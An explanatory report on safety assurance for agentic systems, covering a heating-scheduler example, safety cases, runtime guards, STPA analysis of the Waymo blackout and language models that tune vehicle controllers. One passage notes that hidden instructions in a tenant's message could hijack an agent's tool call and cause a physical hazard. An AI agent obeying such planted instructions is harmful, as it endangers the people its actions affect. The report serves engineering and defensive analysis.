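# Safety assurance for agentic systems that combine language models, world models, optimisers and human operators

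## The parts of these systems and what safety assurance asks of them

An agentic system pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps, only some of which people direct. Many agentic systems combine four kinds of part. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, draws up the plan. A world model predicts how the environment will change, including in response to an action. An optimiser searches for the option that scores best on a stated objective within stated limits. Human operators supervise the system, answer its questions, approve its actions or take over. Engineers are building or proposing such systems for cars, robots, power grids, software operations and laboratories. Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This is hard for these systems because the whole can cause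 harm even when every part works as designed.

### Four parts in one heating system

Consider an imaginary block of flats for older tenants, with electric heaters, an agent that schedules them and a caretaker who supervises the agent.

The language model reads the caretaker's instructions, tenants' messages, the electricity tariff and the equipment manuals, and writes a plan such as "common room at 20 °C by eight, no flat below 18 °C, as little power as possible before six". *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning and found response times of seconds to minutes per cycle. Control loops in buildings have cycles ranging from seconds, for a fast air damper, to several minutes, for chiller sequencing. A language model can therefore set goals for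 a fast loop but is too slow to run inside it. Its typical error is a well-formed but wrong answer. The review describes generated building models that compile and run with the wrong floor area or heating schedule, and recommendations that change from one run to the next. The studies most often used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models are far more capable, but a fluent wrong answer is hard to spot even if it becomes rare.

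For the flats, the world model takes in room temperatures, a weather forecast and a proposed heating schedule, and puts out predicted temperatures. A version simple enough to write down treats each room as one body that leaks heat to the outdoors:

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + a(Oₖ − Tₖ) + b·uₖ + wₖ

Here T is the room temperature at step k, O the outdoor temperature, and u the heater's output between 0 and 1. The number a is the share of the indoor-outdoor temperature difference that the room loses in one step, b is the rise per step at full power, and w stands for everything else, such as an open door. With fifteen-minute steps, a = 0.02, b = 0.6 °C and 0 °C outside, a room at 18 °C needs nine steps at full power, or two and a quarter hours, to reach 20 °C. A computer works this out in well under a second. An exercise in *Tev* (2026), a collection of long tasks for AI agents, also uses fifteen-minute steps.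 The agent fits a thermal model to a simulator's records and then controls a one-zone building for seven days. A digital twin is a world model of one particular installation, which engineers build from its records and keep current with its measurements. World models err mostly by omission. The room model above, for example, has no separate term for sunshine or for the time a radiator takes to warm up.

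The optimiser takes the predictions, the tariff and the limits, and produces a schedule. The controller in *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) follows the usual procedure. It uses predicted room conditions and expected occupancy to compute a sequence of future heating and cooling setpoints, applies only the first pair, and computes again at the next step, so each new measurement can correct the plan. An optimiser can solve the problem it is given well and still produce a bad schedule, because the objective or the predictions are wrong. If the objective includes the cost of electricity but not the temperature of the corridor, the corridor goes cold. If the world model wrongly predicts that a schedule will be cheap, the optimiser will rank that schedule highly.

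The caretaker receives alarms, a summary of the plan and complaints made in person, and responds with approvals, overrides and answers. A response takes minutes in working hours and perhaps until morning at night. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that reviewers may mistake fluent tool output for real understanding of the system, and discover how little they understood only when someone asks them to explain it. The language model can make this worse because, as Neubauer and colleagues point out, its explanation of a control decision can be coherent, persuasive and false, and only a reader with expertise in heating is likely to notice. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, consider it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

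In their review of the literature up to March 2026, Neubauer and colleagues found no sustained operational deployment of systems like this one, and rated 63 of the 66 studies as research only. The best field evidence comes from an office where a language model chose the setpoints for about seven and a half weeks and cut energy use by 47.9%. For now, the reviewers recommend using the language model for advice and the physics-based solver for decisions, with a hard-coded fallback for both. A fallback is a simpler behaviour that a system switches to when its normal behaviour can no longer be trusted.

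### From the system boundary to the safety case

Assurance starts with deciding what counts as the system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) identifies drawing the boundary too narrowly as a cause of failure in complex systems. In the flats, a boundary around the scheduling software alone would leave out the caretaker, the building's power supply and the tenants who open windows. Zhu and Cai propose analysing four elements together: the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), the environment, and the person or institution that delegates authority. The analysis should also cover attackers. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how researchers validate agentic systems, describes how hidden instructions in a message can hijack a tool call and so cause a physical hazard. Any tenant's message could contain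 such instructions.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which engineers have shown a system to be safe and may let it run. For the flats, those conditions might be outdoor temperatures above −10 °C, working sensors in every flat and a caretaker who can arrive within half an hour. Something has to detect when the conditions no longer hold. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that leaving the domain should trigger the fallback. In the flats, that could be a plain thermostat.

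A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. One established way to find hazards is to ask, for each output, what follows if it is late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that AI calls for extra prompts, such as "is a lie". If a heating plan is late, tenants eat breakfast in the cold. A false message that flat 12 is warm is worse, because it means that nobody checks on the tenant.

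Requirements turn hazards into limits on what may happen in the world, such as "no occupied flat stays below 16 °C for more than an hour", and state how often the system may break them. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to requirements that did not cover the hazards, rather than to software that failed to meet its requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

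Engineers then gather evidence, but testing alone can justify only modest claims about reliability. If a system runs for n hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is about even. Airliners must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing would take around 115,000 years. The heating does not need to be that reliable, but to show by testing alone that it fails dangerously only once a decade, the owner would still need roughly a decade of trouble-free running. Knowledge of the design can reduce the testing needed. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure support a forecast of about 10n more. Engineers can gain that confidence in conventional software by analysing its design, but Bloomfield and Rushby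 think they mostly cannot do so for learned parts, whose inner workings remain opaque.

A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after disasters of their own. The paper also acknowledges that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, a danger that a review raised after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, and that robust evidence of their effectiveness as a form of regulation is lacking. The argument for them is that they force someone to write down why the system should be safe, so that others can challenge the reasoning.

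Safety assurance continues through monitoring once the system is running. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, measurements with thresholds that test the smaller claims in a safety case. For example, the caretaker could count the nights on which any flat falls below 17 °C. If the count rises, the caretaker learns that some claim in the case needs correcting before anyone comes to harm.

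### Why tests of the parts do not settle the safety of the whole

Engineers distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby class many notorious accidents, including Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, as system failures or as small faults that grew into them.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this point formally. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden outcome alone can reach it together whenever it requires a combination of abilities that they hold separately. In the flats, for example, one agent may be able to mute alarms and another to turn heating down. Each is harmless alone, but together they can leave a flat cold without anyone being alerted. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that safe parts make a safe whole, though it does not show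 that combinations are usually unsafe. Anyone who wants to infer the safety of the whole from its parts therefore has to add conditions, as the designers of a three-stage care robot do. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further and treats the pattern of connections between language models as the main determinant of safety. Its evidence shows that early judgements spread down a chain of models whether or not they are correct, but that evidence concerns models that exchange opinions. In a heating system, the system's physical behaviour can also show that a judgement is wrong.

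Four features of mixed assemblies cause trouble again and again:

- The parts run at different speeds, so the language model may finish a plan for conditions that have already passed.
- They rely on the same data, so one bad outdoor sensor can mislead the world model, the optimiser and the caretaker's screen together, a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once because they depend on the same thing.
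- They compete for the same resources, so the heaters and the car chargers can each stay within their own limits and jointly trip the building's supply.
- Each part changes the inputs of the others, so tenants in cool rooms plug in fan heaters, and the next update of the world model credits that warmth to good insulation.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The heating equation separates three things that are often all called uncertainty. One is random variation, the term w, which covers events such as someone propping a door open or a dozen guests warming the common room. Past records show how large such disturbances usually are, and a half-degree margin combined with replanning every 15 minutes absorbs most of them.

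Ignorance of the true state concerns T. Suppose the common-room thermostat hangs in a warm corner and reads one degree too high. At eight o'clock it shows 20 °C, but the air around the tenants is at 19 °C. The remedy is more and better measurement. Replanning does not help, because every new plan starts from the same wrong reading. *A sensor-driven physics-informed neural network for real-time occupant-centric space heating control* (2026) attributes a similar weakness to many published controllers, which rely on a single zone temperature, a few fixed sensors or an average.

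The model itself can be wrong because a or b has the wrong value or because a term is missing. If the room loses heat a quarter faster than the model assumes, a is 0.025 and the warm-up takes sixteen steps instead of nine. Heating that starts at 5.45 to warm the room for breakfast at eight o'clock then reaches the target temperature at 9.45. By 6.45 the measurements show the room a third of a degree behind, but the heater is already at full power. Ten thousand simulated mornings with random values of w would not expose the problem, because they would all use the same wrong a. Only a comparison with the real building can expose it, and whether such comparisons can ever make a world model good enough to support a safety claim is a central dispute in the Safeguarded AI programme.

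### Trust in small guards

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, because nobody understands learned parts well enough to vouch for them, trust should rest on small, conventionally engineered components that check the learned parts while they run. They call these components guards and their position the dependability perspective. The rival approach tries to make the learned parts themselves trustworthy through training, testing and internal restrictions. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) contrasts "safe AI" with the "safe use of AI" and favours the second.

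In the flats, a guard could be a hard-wired thermostat that switches a flat's heater on below 17 °C, regardless of the schedule. A technician can test everything it does in an afternoon. The claim that no flat stays below 16 °C then depends on the thermostat, a large enough heater and the power supply, not on the language model's output. A gate is a guard that decides whether each proposed action goes ahead. Runtime assurance is the broader practice of checking a system while it runs and correcting, blocking or replacing its actions when a limit is near. Neubauer and colleagues found no independent sensor watchdogs or hard-coded fallback controllers in current prototypes for buildings.

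The approach works best where a simple instrument can measure the danger. An uncrewed aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace needs only conventional navigation to check its position. A car has to recognise pedestrians, which takes machine learning, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built that way. In the last 5.6 seconds before an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its software changed its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never established her path. A guard that relied on those classifications would have had the same faulty information.

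A second, different perception system helps, but no one knows how much. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish that they are. Simple guards also react crudely. A car that brakes hard for every cardboard box endangers the traffic behind it, so designers have to plan the guard and the system it guards together.

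Eight cases follow, each with a question of its own:

- Robotaxis and their remote assistants in the San Francisco blackout: what happens when many cars need human help at once?
- Language models that adjust vehicle controllers: how can a slow part safely retune a fast one?
- A care robot checked in three stages: when do separate guarantees add up to one for the whole task?
- A power grid assistant that needs an operator's approval: how much protection does the approval give?
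- A grid agent and a safety check that rely on the same data: what is the check worth if the data are wrong?
- Software agents that share approvals and locks: how can agents that each follow the rules still get in each other's way?
- Laboratories run by language models, optimisers, robots and chemists: who or what stops an unsafe experiment?
- The Safeguarded AI programme, a British public research effort: what does a proof about a world model establish about the world?

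## Robotaxis and their remote assistants in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software can't confidently choose how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a staff member who reviews the situation and replies with information or advice. On 20 December 2025, a power failure disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. So many cars sent questions at once that replies were delayed, and some cars waited at junctions.

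### From the substation fire to the suspension

The power failure began with a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation. According to PG&E, the main outage started at 1.09 pm and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of those the company serves in the city (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home.

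In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) stated that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. Waymo designed them to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then goes in turn. This usually worked. Waymo's public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In some cases, however, the software requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

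According to the filing, the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began to call some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed the service the next day, except where the power was still off.

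*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, describes a fire crew that reached the burning substation at 2.20 pm and had to move a Waymo out of the way. A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance that set out at 5.14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a building fire. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. The agency warns that its staff recorded only some of what happened and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

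Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo also points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. A stop of forty minutes would count the same as one of two minutes, and Waymo keeps the durations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much disruption the stops caused.

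### Learned models, checks and people

The driving software centres on a large learned model that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as a world model. Its fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Its slow part is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images), which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. This model helps with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. In August 2026 Waymo (2026) called such models too slow for real-time control, so they supply hints to the faster software. A third part, the decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. It is therefore both predictor and planner, and Waymo describes no separate optimiser. An onboard validation layer acts as a gate by checking the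 paths that the learned model generates.

Waymo trains and tests this software in a simulator, and another learned model, the Critic, searches the records for poor driving. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a newer simulation model that generates artificial camera and lidar data for scenes the cars have rarely or never encountered.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They do not watch particular cars or steer them. Waymo explains in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that each request goes to an available assistant with the right certificate, who answers within seconds on average and then returns to a common pool. The software usually works out the answer itself before the assistant replies, and it can reject advice that looks unsafe. During the blackout,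 however, cars that had asked for confirmation at dark traffic signals waited for the reply.

### How single requests became a backlog

In a hypothetical fleet, 600 robotaxis share ten remote assistants, who spend two minutes on each request and can together answer 300 an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends one request every ten hours, so 60 arrive per hour and keep two assistants busy. If the cars run into difficulty independently of one another, the hourly total typically varies by about eight in either direction. It would practically never reach 300, so a manager might well think ten assistants were too many.

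A blackout now raises the rate to one request per car per hour. That is still modest for any single car, but the pool receives 600 requests an hour and can answer only half of them. After an hour 300 are waiting, and the last caller waits an hour. If λ requests arrive per hour and the pool can answer μ, a car that sends its request t hours into the surge waits

(λ − μ)t / μ

hours, which in this case equals t. If the rate then falls back to 60 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 240 an hour and takes another 75 minutes to clear. The spare capacity was real, but it was sized for independent requests, and the blackout made them arrive together.

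A real queue can behave worse than this one because a stalled car can block the cars behind it, leading to more requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping the second car in a line achieves nothing until someone has helped the first. Smith argues that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car independently rather than as part of a larger system, and that poor sorting of requests can cause spiralling delays beyond those caused by a staff shortage.

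Staff numbers alone may not explain the backlog in San Francisco. Seventy assistants who took a minute over each answer could handle 4,200 requests an hour. Waymo's cars crossed some 7,000 dark signals all day and, by the company's account, requested help with them only occasionally. The real capacity was certainly smaller, since the assistants also serve other cities and not all of them may answer every kind of request. The figure of 70 also dates from two months after the blackout. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts suspected a loss of mobile coverage, and Smith also raised the possibility that the cars rejected the advice they received. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests but has not published the response times that would settle the matter.

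### Looking for the hazard with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this kind before they cause harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA covers system failures as well as the component failures that older methods look for. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides the work into four steps.

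The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the robotaxis, one loss is a person hurt in a collision, which could happen if a car enters a junction when it is unsafe. Another is a patient who gets help too late, which could happen if a group of cars blocks a road. An analysis that listed only collisions as losses would miss the blocked road, and every cautious stop would count as a success.

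The second step is to draw who controls what, with commands going down and information coming back up:

```
Operations managers
   |  suspend service,           ^  length of queue,
   v  add or move staff          |  calls from the city
Remote assistants (shared pool)
   |  answers and advice         ^  requests from all cars
   v                             |
Driving software in each car
   |  steering, braking          ^  cameras, lidar, radar
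   v                             |
Car, junction and other traffic
```

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) calls a controller's picture of the thing it controls a process model. Each controller acts on its process model, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. Waymo's managers needed an up-to-date picture of the queue. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, which suggests that this information had reached the managers too slowly.

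In the third step the analyst goes through each command and asks how it could be unsafe. An assistant's answer can be:

- Missing: nobody replies, and the car stays at the junction.
- Wrong: the assistant clears the car to go while another vehicle is crossing.
- Too late: the traffic has changed since the car sent its question, or an ambulance is already stuck behind it.
- Ended too soon: the assistant returns to the pool once the car moves, the car stops again halfway across, and its new request joins the back of the queue.

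Remote assistants answered late during the blackout, and three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, one gave a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo that had correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The software sent a query to an assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash. A design that makes a car wait for an answer therefore depends on the answer being right as well as prompt. The software was free to reject bad advice, but that did not keep the car from passing the bus.

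The last step traces each unsafe command to possible causes and turns them into requirements. A late answer could come from too few assistants, a weak connection or a queue in the wrong order. The requirements might then be that no car waits in a junction for longer than a minute, and that a car moves clear of the junction before requesting help. STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on where the analyst draws the boundary. In a diagram with a single car, the assistant would always appear to be free. An analyst could have known to draw the boundary around the fleet, since Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency planning that allows for overwhelmed remote assistants.

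### When stopping stops being safe

Stopping is usually a sensible fallback when a single car can't work out how to proceed, because the car can no longer run into anything, other drivers can pass, and someone will resolve the problem in a few minutes. This reasoning depends on the rest of the street working normally, so it fails when hundreds of cars stop on the same evening, on streets that ambulances and fire engines need more than usual. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside their home and that a taxi driver swerved through them to make a pick-up.

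Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He is more worried about an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis stopped in the road.

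Smith's objection also applies to the individual car. A minimal risk condition is the state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue, and Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard for where the car stops. Under the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without human help. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars can find a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. The cars at the dark junctions had sent queries to the assistants and were waiting for replies, as Waymo says they were designed to do.

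Waymo's usual evidence of safety does not cover this hazard. The company reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over its first 127 million miles without a driver. That is a strong result for a car in traffic, but it counts only crashes, so it leaves out delayed ambulances.

Suspending the service is a fallback for the whole fleet, but it can be slow because cars returning to a depot must first get through the streets that caused the problem. Some of Waymo's facilities also had no power that evening. The many reports that arrived after 5.55 pm suggest that the withdrawal took a long time. The order to suspend therefore has to come early. In the invented fleet, 50 requests arrive in the first five minutes of the surge, compared with the normal five, and only 25 cars are waiting. An alarm at that point lets managers act while the backlog is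 still manageable.

Zoox, a competitor that Amazon owns, told Senator Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when the assistants approach their limit. Applied to the invented fleet, this safeguard would allow at most 300 cars in a blackout area, and fewer with a sensible margin. If a fleet's operational design domain includes dark signals, it should also state how many cars may encounter them at once, a limit that the domain of a single car doesn't need.

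### Waymo's changes and the events of 2026

In response to critics, Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to a larger fleet. By the end of January 2026 it had added the alert for surges and a way for staff to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more information and send fewer requests. In the same filing Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking.

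Marking a region addresses the cause of the overload, because it reduces demand when every car would otherwise send the same request. The same four questions apply to this new command: staff may forget to mark the region, mark the wrong streets, mark it late or leave the mark in place after the power returns. Marking also removes some human checks in the conditions for which Waymo introduced them. The power grid case below covers how much such checks add to safety.

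Waymo apologised at a hearing of the city's supervisors on 2 March. SFCTA's summary records that the company had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars in operation or to say when it would have more capacity to respond. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, and that no federal standards govern remote assistance.

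San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. The city had reason to doubt voluntary arrangements because, during an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reports that Waymos later ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the city over the Fourth of July holiday. The trigger was different from the blackout, but many cars again needed rescue at the same time. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

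By November Waymo was withdrawing cars earlier. According to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), the company monitored an approaching storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at around 11 am. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On 23 November, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that Waymo had agreed to stop service before the next storm's rain arrived. Stopping early depends on a forecast, which isn't available for substation fires or earthquakes.

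Regulators acted on other faults in the meantime. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from California's freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents. At the end of the month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), one reason was that the cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. That fault matters in a blackout, when officers direct traffic in place of the lights.

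It is not yet clear whether the changes made after the blackout work. Waymo's filing contains no test results for the surge alert or the regional marking, and the storms tested the decision to withdraw the fleet, not the handling of dark signals. Simulated driving would cover only part of the problem. Waymo's description of its simulator includes weather, junctions and the behaviour of other road users, but doesn't mention a queue of assistants, a hotline or a depot without power. Koopman has proposed mock disaster drills with city officials, and a paper that Wansley co-wrote two months before the blackout recommended that regulators make companies take part in simulated emergencies. A useful drill would darken several hundred signals at once, with the usual number of assistants on duty, and measure how long the last car waits for an assistant.

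## Language models that adjust vehicle controllers

The robotaxis in San Francisco stood still while they waited for slow answers. If a car keeps driving while it waits, the answer is partly out of date when it arrives. This problem arises in designs that place a language model above a conventional controller, the software that turns goals into steering, throttle and braking. *LanguageMPC* (2023) introduced the design for cars. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026) describes later systems that tune the controllers of trucks in a platoon (a convoy of trucks that each automatically follow the one ahead) or improve the motion model of a ship.

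A passenger can tell such a system to hurry or to drive more gently, and the language model may handle situations the engineers did not foresee. But the controller issues commands many times a second, and the language model often needs several seconds to answer.

### Model predictive control

The fast part is often a model predictive controller (MPC), which replans after every step, like the heating scheduler, but many times a second. An optimiser uses a simple world model of the vehicle to predict the next second or so, and looks for the steering and acceleration commands that best meet its objective within the limits.

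Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, gave a language model access to the settings of such a controller in a car one-tenth of full size. In simplified form, the cost at each predicted step is

qₙ·n² + qᵥ·(v − v_ref)² + qₐ·φ² + a penalty for abrupt commands

Here n is the car's distance from the planned line, v its speed, v_ref the target speed and φ the error in its heading. The weights q set how much each error counts. Suppose the car is half a metre off the line and 1 m/s too slow. If qₙ and qᵥ are both 1, the offset adds 0.25 to the total the optimiser minimises and the speed error adds 1, so the optimiser mostly corrects the speed. If qₙ rises to 40, the offset adds 10, and the optimiser mostly corrects the offset instead. A language model can therefore change how the car drives by adjusting these weights,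 without controlling the steering directly.

The limits on speed, steering and distance to the edge of the track are separate from the controller's objective function, and every valid plan must respect them. This guarantees that the car stays within the limits, but only for as far ahead as the controller plans and only if its world model is right. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds and about 19 metres to stop. A controller that plans one second ahead can therefore find a collision-free plan for that second when it is already too late to stop. Designers address this by making the controller plan further ahead, or by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe.

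### Commands, targets and tuning

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) gave four general-purpose models direct control of a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. Each command set the steering, the speed and a duration, after which the car braked. The median time to issue a command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. Of the eleven attempts, only Astra's second reached the finish, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. The safety driver braked to end the other ten. Eight of those ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on, so faster responses alone would not have prevented most of the failures.

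When the language model commanded the car directly, the surrounding software could guarantee very little. It rejected requests above a maximum speed and stopped the car when a command ran out, but only the safety driver could keep the car off the kerb. Even the speed was uncertain, since one car reached 2.8 m/s after a request for 1 m/s.

A language model can instead set targets and leave the motion to the controller. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated motorway in which GPT-4o chose only between moving left, moving right and staying in lane. The model predictive controller (MPC) checked whether it could carry out each request within its limits. If not, it kept to the limits of the old task while steering the car towards a position where the new one was possible. If that took too long, it rejected the request and notified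 the language model.

In tests with GPT-4o, safety came from the vehicle controller rather than the prompt. The researchers told GPT-4o that the passengers were in a hurry and ran 30 trips of 50 seconds in heavy traffic. With a model predictive controller (MPC), none ended in a collision. With a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change but does not plan around other cars, only 4 of 30 trips avoided a collision. When the researchers deleted the prompt's request to keep a safe distance, the MPC had to help with 52 of 158 lane changes, up from 7 of 133, but there were still no collisions.

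Thirty trips without a crash are still weak evidence, since a system that crashed on one trip in ten would have about a 4% chance of completing them all safely. The simulation also paused while GPT-4o produced its answer, so the test left out the effect of that delay. The solver penalised breaches of the limits heavily but did not rule them out, planned only one second ahead and assumed that other cars would hold their speed.

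Under this arrangement, a sound controller can guarantee that the vehicle pursues a target within the limits, but not that the target is sensible. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) uses a language model to choose a ship's heading when another vessel comes too close. In one encounter, two configurations of the language model recommended left turns to headings of 348 and 328 degrees. An autopilot can hold either heading precisely, even if the heading is wrong. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026) adds a world model to language-model planning for marine craft, on the grounds that learning how people write about drag does not teach a language model how drag affects a trajectory.

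Baumann's car uses language models to tune its controller. A first module compares two seconds of driving data with an instruction such as "Drive normally!". If the driving does not match the instruction, a second module proposes new weights and limits for the controller. In simulation, the best of the small models that could run on the car reduced errors by an average of 52% across four tasks, compared with the default settings. Another small model, without extra training or hints about the controller, made the ride far jerkier and failed to complete one of the tasks.

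Baumann and colleagues say the MPC ensures safety by keeping the car within set limits, but the language model can change those limits. In their printed example, the language model is told to reverse the car. Its answer fixes the speed at −1 m/s, allows the steering angle to change in only one direction, and restricts the change in speed to between −50 and −1. Taken literally, these settings require the speed to stay constant and also keep falling. A short program could catch this contradiction before the settings reached the controller.

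Tuning can offer the strongest guarantee if engineers fix the safety limits and software outside the language model keeps the controller's weights within a range the engineers have analysed. The controller then stays within the same limits whatever the language model outputs. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026), which uses a later version of the design, rewards the language model for valid parameters during training. This makes invalid parameters rarer, but a check outside the model can block all of them.

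### What delay does to a controller

A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 metres while a model takes two seconds to answer, and a gap in the next lane may have closed by then. The Corolla was much slower, but under Astra's control it still typically moved about four metres between the last picture and the start of the next command.

Delay also limits how strongly a controller may correct an error. Suppose a car is e metres from the centre of its lane and the controller removes the error at rate k, using a measurement that is τ seconds old:

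de/dt = −k·e(t − τ)

Without delay, any positive k brings the car back, and a larger k does it faster. A delay makes the controller keep correcting after the car has reached the centre, because the old measurement still shows an error. The car overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side. The swings die out only if kτ is below π/2, about 1.57. This limit is the point where a steady swing, e = cos ωt, first satisfies the equation as k rises from zero. At that point ω = k and ωτ = π/2, which means that the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

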